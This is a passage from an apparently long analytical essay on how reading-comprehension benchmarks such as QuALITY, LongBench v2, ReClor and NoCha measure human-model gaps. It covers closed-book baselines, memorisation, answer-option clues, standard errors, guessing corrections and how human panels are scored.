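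Luck alone could produce such a split, just as it can make a model fail a question on a single run. If all 503 questions were equally difficult and the easy part were the ones that one expert answered correctly and quickly, that expert would still score 100% on the easy part and much less on the hard part. A second expert would score about 54% on both.

The labels do contain some information about difficulty, because the stronger models also did better on the easy part, by 15 points for o1-preview and 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts scored 33 points above o1-preview on easy questions and 27 below it on hard ones, but these gaps don't reliably show how people compare with the model, because the same expert answers were used to sort the questions and to score the experts. QuALITY avoids this problem because its human score came from new readers who hadn't helped set the HARD labels.

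### Whether o1-preview surpassed human experts

LongBench v2 reported that o1-preview, at 57.7%, surpassed the human experts by 4 points. The scores do differ by that much, but the gap is only about 20 of the 503 questions. With that many questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could easily produce it. The lead also shrinks to 2.2 points if both sides get guessing credit for questions on which they gave no valid answer.

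The lead was also inconsistent. Compared with the experts, o1-preview got roughly 28 more questions right on documents under 32,000 words, 12 fewer on those between 32,000 and 128,000, and 5 more on the longest. The builders warn that the mix of tasks differs between these groups, so this isn't a clean measure of the effect of length. The model had a handicap too. It could take in only about 128,000 tokens, so the builders cut out the middle of longer documents.

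The result supports the claim that in late 2024 a model could answer questions about a long document roughly as well as a well-educated person with a search tool and 15 minutes. That is the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to give a long report to a model or to a busy colleague. The result doesn't show that o1-preview understood the documents as well as someone who had read them.

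An untimed human score would have helped to test that second claim. If careful readers had scored 90%, they would have beaten o1-preview by 32 points, and most of the model's errors would have been failures to understand text that people can understand. If they had scored 65%, their lead would have been only 7 points, and many of the questions would have been doubtful or too specialised. The published results are compatible with either possibility. The builders' check of 70 questions makes the first more likely, but they had the keyed answers and the evidence, so their success doesn't show how often a reader would find the answers unaided.

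The obstacle was cost. At 250 words a minute, the average document of 104,000 words takes about seven hours to read, so one careful reading for each question would take roughly 3,500 hours. At the reviewers' rate of 25 yuan for 15 minutes, that is 350,000 yuan, three and a half times what the builders spent on the entire test. A random sample of 50 questions would have cost about 35,000 yuan. If readers scored 90% on that sample, the margin of error would have been roughly 8 points either way, small enough to tell 90% from 65%.

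### Scores without the documents

The builders also gave five models the questions and options without the documents. Four of them scored between 25.8% and 30.0%, and GPT-4o scored 33.1%. But C is the right answer to about 30% of the questions, so always choosing C would score nearly as high as GPT-4o.

The overall figure hides large differences between kinds of text.

| Accuracy in % | Questions | Experts | GPT-4o with the document | GPT-4o without it |
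|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single documents | 175 | 55 | 48.6 | 40.0 |
| Several documents | 125 | 36 | 44.0 | 25.6 |
| Learning a skill or language from a long text | 81 | 63 | 58.0 | 32.1 |
| Code repositories | 50 | 44 | 56.0 | 34.0 |
| Dialogue histories | 39 | 79 | 46.2 | 38.5 |
| Tables and knowledge graphs | 33 | 73 | 51.5 | 18.2 |

GPT-4o answered 40.0% of the single-document questions correctly without the text and 48.6% with it. These questions make up about a third of the test and include the ones on novels. Assuming GPT-4o guessed evenly among the answer choices on the questions it couldn't solve, it solved about 20% without the document and 31% with it. Its score of 48.6% is therefore poor evidence of how well it read the documents.

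The LongBench v2 paper suggests that the models had seen some of the novels, papers and code during training. That is plausible, but a model can also do well without the document because the right option looks more sensible than the distractors, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from these scores. Reviewers were told to reject common questions about well-known documents, but they had to judge this themselves because the three filter models always received the document. Running the models without it would have taken very little compute and could have flagged many of these questions before human review.

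### Scores in 2026

Models have since moved well past the experts' 53.7%. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares a model from SK Telecom, the Korean telecommunications company, with three other models whose weights anyone can download. LongBench v2 is meant to be entirely in English, so SK Telecom removed 87 questions that contained Chinese characters, in places such as code comments and passages of Chinese or Japanese text. The main comparison uses the remaining 416 questions, and an appendix gives the scores on the full test.

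| Accuracy in % | All 503 questions | The 416 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.8 | 63.2 |
| A.X K2 | 62.2 | 63.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 61.4 | 61.3 |

Removing the 87 questions moves A.X K2 from third place to second. Judging by the scores, it had answered about 54% of them correctly, against 67% for Qwen3.5. Removing them also changes what the test covers, since it takes out 40% of the questions on code repositories and a third of those on tables and knowledge graphs. The experts scored 53.7% on all 503 questions, so their score is comparable only with the first column. Even in that column, the order of the top three is uncertain, because only 12 questions separate them.

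Closed models scored higher. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave models the full documents and measured 68.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They then stored each document as a file and let the model search it by keyword and read short stretches, with at most 16,000 tokens in view at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% this way and GPT-5.6 Sol 72.6%.

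The second arrangement resembles what the experts did in 2024, when they searched a document and read around the matches. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 19 points over them is much too large to be chance, and larger than the three-minute filter and the "I don't know" answers could plausibly explain. A person with more time might still do better. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 27% of the questions even with searching. Wrong answer keys would explain only a small part of that at the builders' estimated rate of 3%, and less than half even at 10%.

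## Checking that the passage is needed

A model that answers correctly may not have needed the passage. GPT-4o, for example, answered 40% of *LongBench v2*'s single-document questions correctly without seeing the documents. A test builder needs to know how well a model does without the passage and, when it does well, what it is relying on.

### Three ways to answer without reading

Readers can sometimes work out the answer from the options alone. Suppose a question asks why a captain leaves a letter unopened. Three of the options are "he is tired", "he has lost it" and "he dislikes letters". The fourth is "he suspects that it orders him to turn back, and wants to be able to say he never read it". A reader can pick the fourth without the story because it is longer and more specific than the others and is the only one that sounds like part of a plot.

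An option can also match the passage word for word. A question about the boat passage might ask what Marta gave her brother, with the options "a pair of oars", "the key to the boathouse", "a tin of varnish" and "her place in the race". Only "the key to the boathouse" has all its words in the passage, so a program that counts shared words gets the question right without understanding any of them.

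Finally, a model may have memorised the passage during training. For example, a question about a Sherlock Holmes story might ask why the Red-Headed League pays Jabez Wilson to copy out an encyclopaedia. The options are to get samples of his handwriting for a forged will, to test whether he deserves an inheritance, to keep him out of his shop while thieves dig a tunnel from its cellar, and to pass coded messages. All four are plausible, and a model can't count words in a text it isn't given. But it can still pick the tunnel if its training data included the story or one of its many summaries.

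### QuALITY's checks in 2021

Pang and colleagues looked for clues in the options by training models on the questions and options without the passages. The best of these models, DeBERTaV3-large, got 43.3% on the test portion and 38.2% on its HARD questions. The same model got 55.4% when it also saw about 300 words of excerpts chosen by a search program. If it guessed at random on the questions it couldn't solve, it solved about 24% of the questions without any passage text and 41% with the excerpts.

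The options therefore revealed a good deal about the answers. But the result doesn't mean that 43% of the questions can be answered without the passage, since blind guessing gives 25% and a reader may need the text to confirm a good guess. The 12-point difference also doesn't measure how much the passage would help a careful reader. Pang and colleagues suspected that the models used the excerpts poorly. One small model, T5-base, trained only on QuALITY, scored 30.1% without the excerpts and at most 29.3% with them.

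A low question-only score can also mislead, because the options may contain clues that the model had too little training data to learn. RoBERTa-large got 26.4% after training only on QuALITY's small training set, but 40.4% when it trained first on the school exams in RACE. DeBERTaV3-large got 36.5% after training on RACE alone, so many of the clues are common to multiple-choice questions in general.

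The word-overlap rule, which picks the option with the largest share of its words in the passage, answered only 26.6% of the questions correctly. Matching words against the whole passage is therefore not enough to do well on the test, but this check is weak for long texts. A 5,000-token passage contains most common words, so several options for a question can match it completely, and the rule ignores the question. Correct options matched completely more often than wrong ones, but the rule couldn't use this difference when a wrong option for the same question also matched completely. A stricter check would compare each option only with the few sentences closest to the question.

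Pang and colleagues also tested whether a short excerpt would be enough if a program could find the right one. They used the correct answer as the search query and gave the model the sentences that matched it best. RoBERTa-base had the top score on the development set, 78.3%, compared with 40.0% when the question was the query. Because the top score was still 15 points below the human score, they concluded that the questions require reasoning over the full passage.

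That conclusion is too strong, because the excerpts were made of sentences chosen for their similarity to the right option. A model that trains on such excerpts can learn to pick whichever option resembles them most, and several results suggest that this happened. Models trained only on RACE, which couldn't have learned this strategy, got at most 59.8% with the same kind of excerpts. RoBERTa-base came first, though it is usually one of the weaker models. It did almost as well on HARD questions (77.7%) as on the whole set, and extra training on RACE lowered its score to 70.2%.

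The 78.3% therefore doesn't show that an excerpt is enough for 78% of the questions. Nor do the missing 15 points show that the other questions need the whole passage, since a weak model can misread an excerpt that contains everything needed to answer. Pang and colleagues warn that these scores are of very limited value in ordinary comparisons. A fairer test would retrieve the same number of sentences for each of the four options and give those sentences to people or to a strong model.

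### Why each new model needs its own baseline

Pang and colleagues' leaderboard includes models tested with the passage as recently as September 2024, but its only question-only entries are from December 2021. Subtracting those old baselines from a newer model's score exaggerates how much the model gained from reading the passage, because newer models are better at judging which option sounds right and have trained on far more text, which may include the passages.

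Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) measured newer baselines in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, a study of how to teach a model the contents of a small library. They used QuALITY as a closed-book test, in which the model has to answer without the text. They added the passage's title and author to each question so that it made sense on its own. Their 4,609 questions are QuALITY's training and development portions, while the 2021 result is from the test portion, so the results in the table are only roughly comparable.

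| Accuracy in % | Without the passage | With the passage or excerpts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-large (2021) | 43.3 | 55.4 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (2024) | 44.8 | 72.6 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 51.3 | 86.1 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 39.5 | 60.4 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3 8B after training on texts about the passages | 56.2 | 62.6 | 6.4 |

Someone who subtracted the 2021 baseline from GPT-4's 86.1% would credit the passage with 43 points, but GPT-4's own baseline reduces this to 35.

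The two Llama rows show how much remembering the passages can raise a model's score. Yang and colleagues first trained the model on the passages, which total 1.3 million tokens, and its score without the passages in view fell below the original 39.5%. They then had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each passage and write about how pairs and groups of three were related. After training on the resulting 455 million tokens, the model scored 56.2% without the passages in view. Seeing excerpts now raised its score by only 6 points, down from 21.

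A model is therefore most likely to answer without the passage when much has been written about it, as with famous novels. Pang and colleagues made this criticism of an older test, NarrativeQA, whose books and films are mostly well known. The science fiction stories in QuALITY are more obscure, but most are freely available online.

The latest closed-book results on QuALITY are in Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. They tested six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on 1,000 of the same 4,609 questions, giving the title and author but no text. The models scored between 29.4% and 49.8% before any training on QuALITY, and between 46.4% and 59.3% after training on the stories and on other questions about them. The best trained model scored higher without the passage than the best model of 2021 had with excerpts.

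### Telling memory from guessing

A closed-book score of 50% can come from memory, from good guessing or from both. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored much higher when they saw the passages, and Yang and colleagues took this as evidence that the passages were obscure enough for their experiment. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 got 51.3% without the passages.

The clearest way to separate memory of a passage from clues in the questions and options is to change what a model has read and keep the questions the same. Llama 3 8B was tested on the same options before and after extra training on synthetic texts, which were about the passages in general, not the test questions. Its 17-point rise must therefore come mostly from memory, though its original 39.5% could have come from both.

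To measure memory separately, Atmakuru and Goyal gave each model 150 tokens from a story, let it continue, and counted how many two-word sequences its continuation shared with the next 100 tokens of the real text. The untrained models scored about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could hardly recite the stories, yet the best of them answered nearly half the questions correctly. Most of those correct answers were probably guesses, though a model can also know a plot from summaries without knowing the wording.

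Further training on the stories raised the recitation scores to between 0.36 and 0.66, but no model's accuracy changed by more than 2 points, which could be due to chance. So a model can recite much of a story without being better at answering questions about it. A recitation test may detect memorization that doesn't help a model answer, and may miss the more useful knowledge that Llama acquired from GPT-4's texts.

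The later gains in the same study are harder to interpret. Atmakuru and Goyal trained the models on 3,609 questions, first with explanations that another model had written from the stories and then by rewarding correct answers. They split the questions at random, so the 1,000 test questions often shared stories and writers with the training questions. The models may have learned to use what they remembered of the stories, picked up plot details from the explanations, or learned the writers' habits. Pang and colleagues had guarded against models learning these habits by keeping most writers' questions within a single portion of the dataset. Training another set of models on only the questions and answers would show how much the habits contribute.

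Two other checks need no training. The first is to remove the title, author and characters' names. If a model's closed-book score then falls, it was probably relying on memory. The second is to withhold the answer options as well as the passage. A model that can still name the colonel's poisoner has almost certainly memorized the novel's plot.

Even a closed-book score at chance level doesn't prove that a passage is new to a model. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, point out that a model may remember a book too poorly to answer without it, but well enough to benefit from that memory when given the text. Changing the names doesn't reliably hide a book either. They showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels in which the builders of another test had replaced the names, and it recognised the originals and identified the changes.

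### Setting aside the questions that models can guess

A builder can find questions with clues in their options by running models without the passage. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) did this in *ReClor* with 6,138 logical reasoning questions, mostly from the American admission exams for business and law schools. Each question comes with an argument of about 74 words and asks, for example, which option would weaken it. Professional test writers wrote the questions, but clues remained. The word "motive" appeared 23 times in the options of the training questions, and 65% of those times it was in a right answer, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Right answers were also about one token longer than wrong ones on average.

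Yu and colleagues trained five models on the options alone, without the questions or arguments, and repeated the training four times for each model with different random starting points. The models averaged 42% to 43% on the 1,000 test questions. A question went into an EASY set if at least one of the five models got it right all four times, and into a HARD set otherwise. This gave 440 EASY and 560 HARD questions. (QuALITY uses the same names for a split based on hurried readers.)

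The split reversed how the model compared with people. The model in the table is RoBERTa-large, which saw the full questions and had trained on RACE first. The human score comes from ten graduate students who each answered ten questions.

| Accuracy in % | All | EASY | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 63.0 | 57.1 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa-large (2020) | 65.1 | 78.9 | 54.3 |
| Human-model gap, in points | −2.1 | −21.8 | 12.9 |

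The model appeared to match the students on the whole test, but much of its success came on questions that models could answer from the options alone. There were only about 58 human answers on HARD questions, and the 12.9-point gap is about twice its standard error, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Part of the gap also comes from the way Yu and colleagues chose the questions. They classed a question as EASY if four copies of one model all answered it correctly. Luck plays a larger role in this than they argued. Their figure of 0.4%, the chance that blind guessing gets the same question right four times in a row, assumes independent guesses, but copies of one model trained on the same data tend to make the same choices. If all four pick the longest option, they will all be right on a quarter of the questions even when length is unrelated to the answer. Moving those questions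 to EASY leaves the HARD set with too many questions on which the models' usual choices are wrong. Larger models that saw only the options scored 21% to 25% on the HARD set, at or slightly below chance. Like AFLite and other adversarial filters, this one lowers the scores of models that resemble the model used for filtering.

The filter costs little to run, but it leaves fewer questions. If QuALITY's builders had lost 44% of their questions to it, the cost of each remaining question would have risen from $9.10 to about $16. Running the filter before paying readers to check the questions would avoid some of that increase. Yu and colleagues kept both the EASY and HARD sets and reported scores for each, which discards no questions and lets users see how much a model's score depends on guessable ones. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) still includes ReClor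 among its reasoning tests. But the EASY and HARD labels reflect what five models could guess in 2020, so a builder would need to repeat the procedure with current models.

### New books and paired claims

Filtering on the options doesn't stop a model from answering from memory. The most direct protection is a passage that didn't exist when the model was trained. Karpinska and colleagues built NoCha from 67 books, of which 63 were published in 2023 or 2024 and four were classics. They hired people who had already read the books to write pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. For the boat story, a pair might be "Marta gave her brother the key although he had left part of the hull bare" and "Marta gave her brother the key because he had painted the whole hull".

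The model gets the whole book and judges one claim at a time. Each pair has one true claim and one false one, and the model scores only if it judges both correctly. Random guessing therefore gives 25%, and a model that calls everything true gets zero. In 2024, GPT-4o had the best score of the eleven models, with 55.8% of pairs right, though it judged 76.7% of single claims correctly. One small open model accepted 78% of the true claims but rejected only 19% of the false ones, and got 7.5% of the pairs right.

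Other people who had read six of the books judged 152 of the claims and agreed with the writers on 148, or 97.4%. Karpinska and colleagues compared a similar human figure with GPT-4o's 55.8%, but the human figure is per claim and the model's is per pair. If the four disagreements fell in four different pairs, the human score by pair would be about 95%, so the gap is about 40 points either way.

The pairs also make wording and length less useful as clues, because both claims are similar in these respects. Plausibility can still help, since a model that has never seen the book may find the true claim more believable. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4o only five short excerpts from each book, it got 28.2% of the pairs right, close to chance. This suggests that few pairs can be guessed, but it is not a reliable baseline, because the model rejected most claims, true or false, when it had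 so little text.

A model can also judge a claim correctly without having understood the book. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for claims about seven books that the researchers had read. Among correctly judged claims, the share with a faulty explanation ranged from 17% for Claude 3 Opus to 66% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

NoCha's claims were cheap because nobody had to be paid to read a novel. Writing and checking 1,001 pairs cost $3,330, or about $3.33 per pair, compared with about $27 per question for *LongBench v2*. The $3,330 excludes the roughly 160 hours that each of two researchers spent reviewing the claims, and about $8,000 for running the closed models. The size of such a test is also limited, because writers found it much harder to write good pairs after the first 10 to 15 for a book.

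The greater drawback is that part of the test is secret. Karpinska and colleagues released only the claims about the classics, because the recent books are under copyright and publishing the other claims would let developers train on them. Other researchers can't inspect the rest or run new models on it themselves. QuALITY's builders instead used openly licensed texts, which anyone can download or train on.

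A model trained in 2026 may well have seen novels from 2023, along with their reviews and fan discussions. A NoCha score is therefore good evidence of reading only if the model's training data ends before the books came out. For the same reason, the 55.8% from 2024 and a later model's score on the same books would not measure quite the same thing. Karpinska and colleagues planned regular updates and had collected claims about roughly ten more books by the time they published.

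### Hidden answer keys and shuffled options

Withholding a test's answer key keeps developers from training on it, by accident or on purpose. QuALITY's test answers are secret, and developers have to submit their models' answers to the test's builders to get a score. Yu and colleagues set up a public scoring server for ReClor. Even without the key, a model may still have memorized the passages or use clues in the answer options.

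A hidden answer key also helps only if researchers test models on the questions it covers. Scoring submissions takes continuing work, and researchers often prefer questions they can mark themselves. Both closed-book studies of QuALITY, including the one from 2026, used the training and development questions, whose answers have been public for years. Some of the models in those studies may have seen the answers, although Atmakuru and Goyal think this is unlikely for their models because scores kept rising during training.

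Shuffling the options is the easiest repair. It removes clues from position, such as C being the answer to 30% of *LongBench v2* questions, and makes it useless to memorize only the letter of an answer. A model that has memorized the wording of the right option will still find it. The builder also has to rewrite options such as "both A and B", which shuffling would break.

Yu and colleagues shuffled ReClor's options and deleted one of the four wrong options at random, mainly for copyright reasons. The deletion makes the questions differ slightly more from the published exams, but it raises the chance score from 20% to 25%. In about a quarter of the questions, it also removes the wrong option that the most readers would have chosen.

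## Measuring the human-model gap

In 2021, people scored 93.5% on QuALITY and the best model scored 55.4%, a human-model gap of 38.1 points. No reasonable change in measurement method would close this gap, but several would move it by five or ten points, more than the whole gap on LongBench v2.

Pang and colleagues measured human accuracy on 20 randomly chosen passages with 367 questions. Three readers who hadn't worked on the passage before answered each question, and their answers didn't count toward the key. Their majority vote matched the key on 343 questions, or 93.5%. The model's 55.4% is its accuracy on all 2,128 questions in the test set, and is the best result among 36 combinations of model, training data and excerpts. Choosing the best combination after seeing the scores slightly overstates the models' performance, though the next best was less than a point behind.

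The people and the model therefore answered different sets of questions, although the definition requires the same set. About 45% of the 367 questions people answered were HARD, compared with 49% of the test portion. Weighting the human scores on HARD and EASY questions to match the test portion gives a human score of 93.1% and a gap of 37.7 points, so the mismatch hardly matters here.

### The uncertainty of the two scores

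Another sample of questions would have given slightly different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of such differences. For a share *p* of right answers on *n* independent questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*):

- People: √(0.935 × 0.065 / 367) = 0.013, or 1.3 points
- Model: √(0.554 × 0.446 / 2,128) = 0.011, or 1.1 points

The standard error is 1.3 points for people and 1.1 points for the model. The model's is smaller because it answered almost six times as many questions, even though its accuracy was close to 50%, where chance has the most effect. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, which gives 91.0% to 96.0% for people and 53.3% to 57.5% for the model. The standard error of the gap is √(1.3² + 1.1²) = 1.7 points, so its interval is about 35 to 41 points.

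These intervals are too narrow, because questions about the same passage aren't independent. A reader who mistakes the narrator of a story for the villain may miss four questions at once, and a difficult passage can mislead all three readers. In the extreme case, where the readers get every question on a passage right or every one wrong, the 367 questions carry only as much information as 20 independent ones. The standard error for people would then be √(0.935 × 0.065 / 20), or 5.5 percentage points.

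The true standard error lies between 1.3 and 5.5. A clustered standard error estimates it from how much right and wrong answers bunch together within passages. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on two reading tests. The clustered error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE's high-school questions, which have about three questions per passage, and 3.05 times on DROP, which has about 16.

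QuALITY has about 18 questions per passage. If the scores on any two questions about the same passage had a correlation of 0.1, roughly what the RACE figure implies, QuALITY's standard errors would grow by a factor of about 1.65, and the interval for the gap would run from about 33 to 43 points. With DROP's factor of 3.05, it would run from 28 to 48. Both intervals are well above zero, but a 5-point gap measured the same way would not be clearly distinguishable from zero after either correction.

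Asking more questions about the same 20 passages would do little to narrow the interval. A builder who can pay for 367 human answers learns more from 120 passages with three questions each, but this is expensive because the readers have to read six times as much text, at nearly an hour per passage.

The formulas also become unreliable when there is little data. If readers answer all 20 questions in a sample correctly, the standard error is zero, which implies that readers would never miss a question. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated scores to test confidence intervals built from these formulas. With 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. For independent questions, they recommend the Wilson interval, which allows for errors that haven't yet occurred.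 For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also give overly narrow intervals when there are few questions. They suggest a Bayesian model that lets accuracy vary by passage. QuALITY's human score is based on twenty passages, which is few enough to make this model worth trying.

When people and a model answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question and computing the standard error of the differences. This reduces the error if the same questions are hard for both. But scoring the model only on QuALITY's 367 human-tested questions would discard most of the data and raise the standard error of the gap from 1.7 to nearly 3 points. A builder can report both comparisons, one on the shared questions and one on the full test.

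### Correcting for guessing

The leaderboard that Pang and colleagues maintain lists a second number for each entry, which they call the SAT-style score. The American SAT used to take off a fraction of a point for each wrong answer. On QuALITY, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, and a blank earns nothing:

score = (correct − incorrect/3) / number of questions

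Someone who guesses blindly on four questions gets one right and three wrong on average, for a total of 1 − 3/3 = 0. If no questions are left blank, the formula turns an accuracy of *p* into (4*p* − 1)/3, which is the earlier formula for guessing, rearranged to give the share of questions solved.

Correcting for guessing changes the human score from 93.5% to (3.74 − 1)/3 = 91.3% (the leaderboard lists 91.4) and the model's score from 55.4% to (2.216 − 1)/3 = 40.5%. The gap grows from 38.1 to 50.8 points, though the answers are the same. On any four-option test with no questions left blank, the correction multiplies both the gap and its standard error by 4/3, so it can't make a doubtful gap statistically significant.

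Correcting the human-model gap for guessing is useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. The correction divides the gap by the fraction of questions a random guesser would get wrong. A gap of 20 points becomes 27 on a four-option test and 40 on a true-or-false test, where guessing shrinks the raw gap more.

The correction can also change a ranking when some models leave questions blank, because ordinary accuracy counts blanks as errors. On QuALITY's leaderboard, a system using GPT-4o has an accuracy of 83.1% and one using GPT-4 has 82.6%. Both have an SAT-style score of 77.5, which implies that the GPT-4 system left about 2% of the questions blank.

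A reader who can rule out two distractors on a four-option question has a 50% chance of guessing right, so the correction for guessing doesn't remove all the benefit of guessing. The corrected score is therefore best reported in a second column beside plain accuracy.

### A panel of three and a single reader

QuALITY reports a score of 93.5% for people and 55.4% for the model, but only the human score comes from a majority vote, which removes mistakes that just one of the three readers makes.

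Suppose each reader answers correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.845, this is 0.603 + 0.332 = 0.935. A panel of readers who each score 84.5% can therefore score 93.5%, and the gap between the model and one such reader would be about 29 points.

Real readers share some of their mistakes, since a good distractor tempts several people and all of them are marked wrong when the answer key is faulty. If all three readers on the panel missed the same 5% of questions and made independent errors on the rest, each would score about 88%. If they shared every mistake, each would score 93.5%, the same as the panel. The gap between a single reader and the model is probably between 29 and 38 points. If a model scored 88%, the same uncertainty would make it unclear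 whether the reader or the model was ahead.

Pang and colleagues give one figure for individual readers, who agreed with the final key 91.2% of the time during the main validation. But those readers had helped to set the key by voting, which inflates the figure. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, B and C, the writer marks B, and three readers choose between them at random. Each reader would match an independent key half the time. Under QuALITY's voting rule, when the question gets a key, readers match it 80% of the time on average because their own votes helped decide it. Most of QuALITY's questions are much clearer than that, so the inflation is smaller, but the 91.2% still can't replace an independent test. The separate answers of the three new readers would give the right number directly.

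Some tests use an even more generous rule for people, counting a task as solved if at least two people solve it. *ARCANA* (2026), a set of 200 puzzles about analogies, reports that the average person solved 69% of the puzzles, while 96% were solved by at least two people. Both figures cover the same people and puzzles, so the 27-point difference comes entirely from the counting rule. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, every task was solved by at least two of the 2 to 10 people who tried it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 62% of individual attempts succeeded in the trials behind the set. Part of that difference comes from dropping tasks that people couldn't solve. But if five people each have a 62% chance of solving a task, at least two of them will succeed 93% of the time. The rule is therefore good evidence that a task is solvable, which is what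 the builders wanted it for, but a weak guide to what one person can do.

The fairest comparison for one run of a model is the average score of individual readers. Averaging the accuracies of several runs makes the estimate steadier without raising it on average, so it can still be compared with the score of a single reader. In an example from Miller, averaging four runs instead of using one halves the variance of the score. Taking the majority answer of several runs can raise the score, so that result should be compared with the score of a panel of readers.

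A majority vote among three runs of one model is a poor match for a vote among three people. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on every run, a majority of three runs scores 78%. If it always solves the same 70% of questions and always fails the rest, voting doesn't change its score. Real models fall in between because they repeat some errors across runs, which limits the gain from voting. Three different models are a closer match for three people. In a study of election-related posts on social media, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that voting helped most when it combined different model families, and that five models did slightly worse than three.

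*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured how majority voting affects agreement between models and people labelling the same texts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, replacing single models with a majority of models raised agreement by 0.07 on average, and replacing single people with a majority of people raised it by 0.08. Because voting on either side raises agreement, the paper's main analysis compares one model with one person.

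### Choices that move the gap

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores behind SuperGLUE, a group of ten language tests on which models had beaten people on six. They found that the human scores had been collected in different ways. On most of the tests, including BoolQ, people had answered a sample of 100 questions while models answered the full set. People scored 89.0% on BoolQ, and the best listed model scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the human score has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the model's 3.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

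The choice of human participants matters as much as their number. QuALITY's validators had to pass a reading test that 70% of candidates failed, so a random group of adults would probably have scored lower on QuALITY's questions. Forecasting research shows how much the choice of people can change the result. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of several models had about twice the error of a prediction market, where informed traders bet repeatedly and react to one another. An earlier study had found such a crowd of models about as good as a crowd of people, but those people were generalists who forecast alone and had no particular stake in being right. Both results can be correct because they compare models with different groups.

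Pay affects how hard people try. In the tests that Declerck and colleagues examined, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, though some rates were unknown. The lowest rate was for ReCoRD, a reading test on which models had a clear lead. Declerck and colleagues suggest that poor pay may explain part of that lead, but they didn't test this by paying two groups differently. Models don't respond to pay in the same way. *Artificial Effort* (2026) told 23 models that they would earn money for good answers, and their average accuracy stayed between 68.1% and 68.6% under every version of the instructions. The pay rate can therefore widen a human lead if it is high or create a model lead if it is low.

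Time and tools can change the human score more than anything else. LongBench v2's experts scored 53.7% with a search function and at most 15 minutes for documents that take hours to read, while QuALITY's readers had the full text and no time limit. The model's score also depends on how much of the text it sees. QuALITY's best model in 2021 saw only excerpts, so its score fairly measures the complete system but understates how well the model understood what it read.

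Removing questions on which readers disagree usually raises the human score more than the model's. In the trial by Nangia and colleagues, the gap for UnifiedQA on questions by expert-trained writers was 3.0 points in the full sample and 6.7 on the questions readers answered unanimously. QuALITY discarded 883 of 7,620 questions before measuring anything. If people would have scored 60% on those and the model 40%, including them would lower the human score to about 89.6% and the model's to 53.6%, for a gap of 36 points instead of 38.

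Test builders have good reasons to remove faulty questions, but the readers who help choose which ones to remove should not also supply the human score. If a builder keeps only the questions on which five readers all chose the keyed answer, then uses those same answers to calculate the human score, it will be 100% however badly they read. The test also understates the ability of a model used to filter questions, because the model got some of the kept questions wrong through bad luck.

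An answer key set by human votes also biases the comparison towards people. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that treating human labels as the truth assumes that people are better than the model under test. When the voters are wrong and the model is right, the model's answer is marked wrong.

### Guidance on human baselines

Declerck and colleagues recommend that test builders describe their annotators' backgrounds, recruitment and hourly pay, report how many people answered each question, explain their method for combining the answers, and publish every individual answer. Publishing the individual answers is the most useful step, because it lets other researchers replace a panel score with an individual one or try a stricter agreement rule.

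More recent guidance comes from people who evaluate powerful models for dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should disclose about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They cite work by Wei and colleagues (2025) on reports that claim a model is above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were. STREAM asks for three things when a report compares a model with people:

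1. a description of the people and how the developer recruited them;
2. statistics on their performance, and any differences between their test and the model's;
3. an account of the conditions under which they worked.

If there is no human score, the developer should explain why and offer another point of comparison. A report can follow all of these reporting rules and still describe a poor baseline, but following them at least allows a reader to notice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that many of the details were given inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

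In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a way to measure how close a system is to the full range of human mental abilities. People and systems should be given the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The researchers would report the percentage of this sample that the system outperforms, rather than the difference between average scores.

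QuALITY's baseline falls short of this standard because its readers were a selected group, its published human score comes from a panel, and its model was given excerpts. But a representative sample would be the wrong choice for making an answer key or supporting the claim that people can find a question's answer, because both require careful readers. A representative sample is suited to claims about how the model compares with ordinary educated adults, so a test builder who wants to make both claims needs two groups of people.

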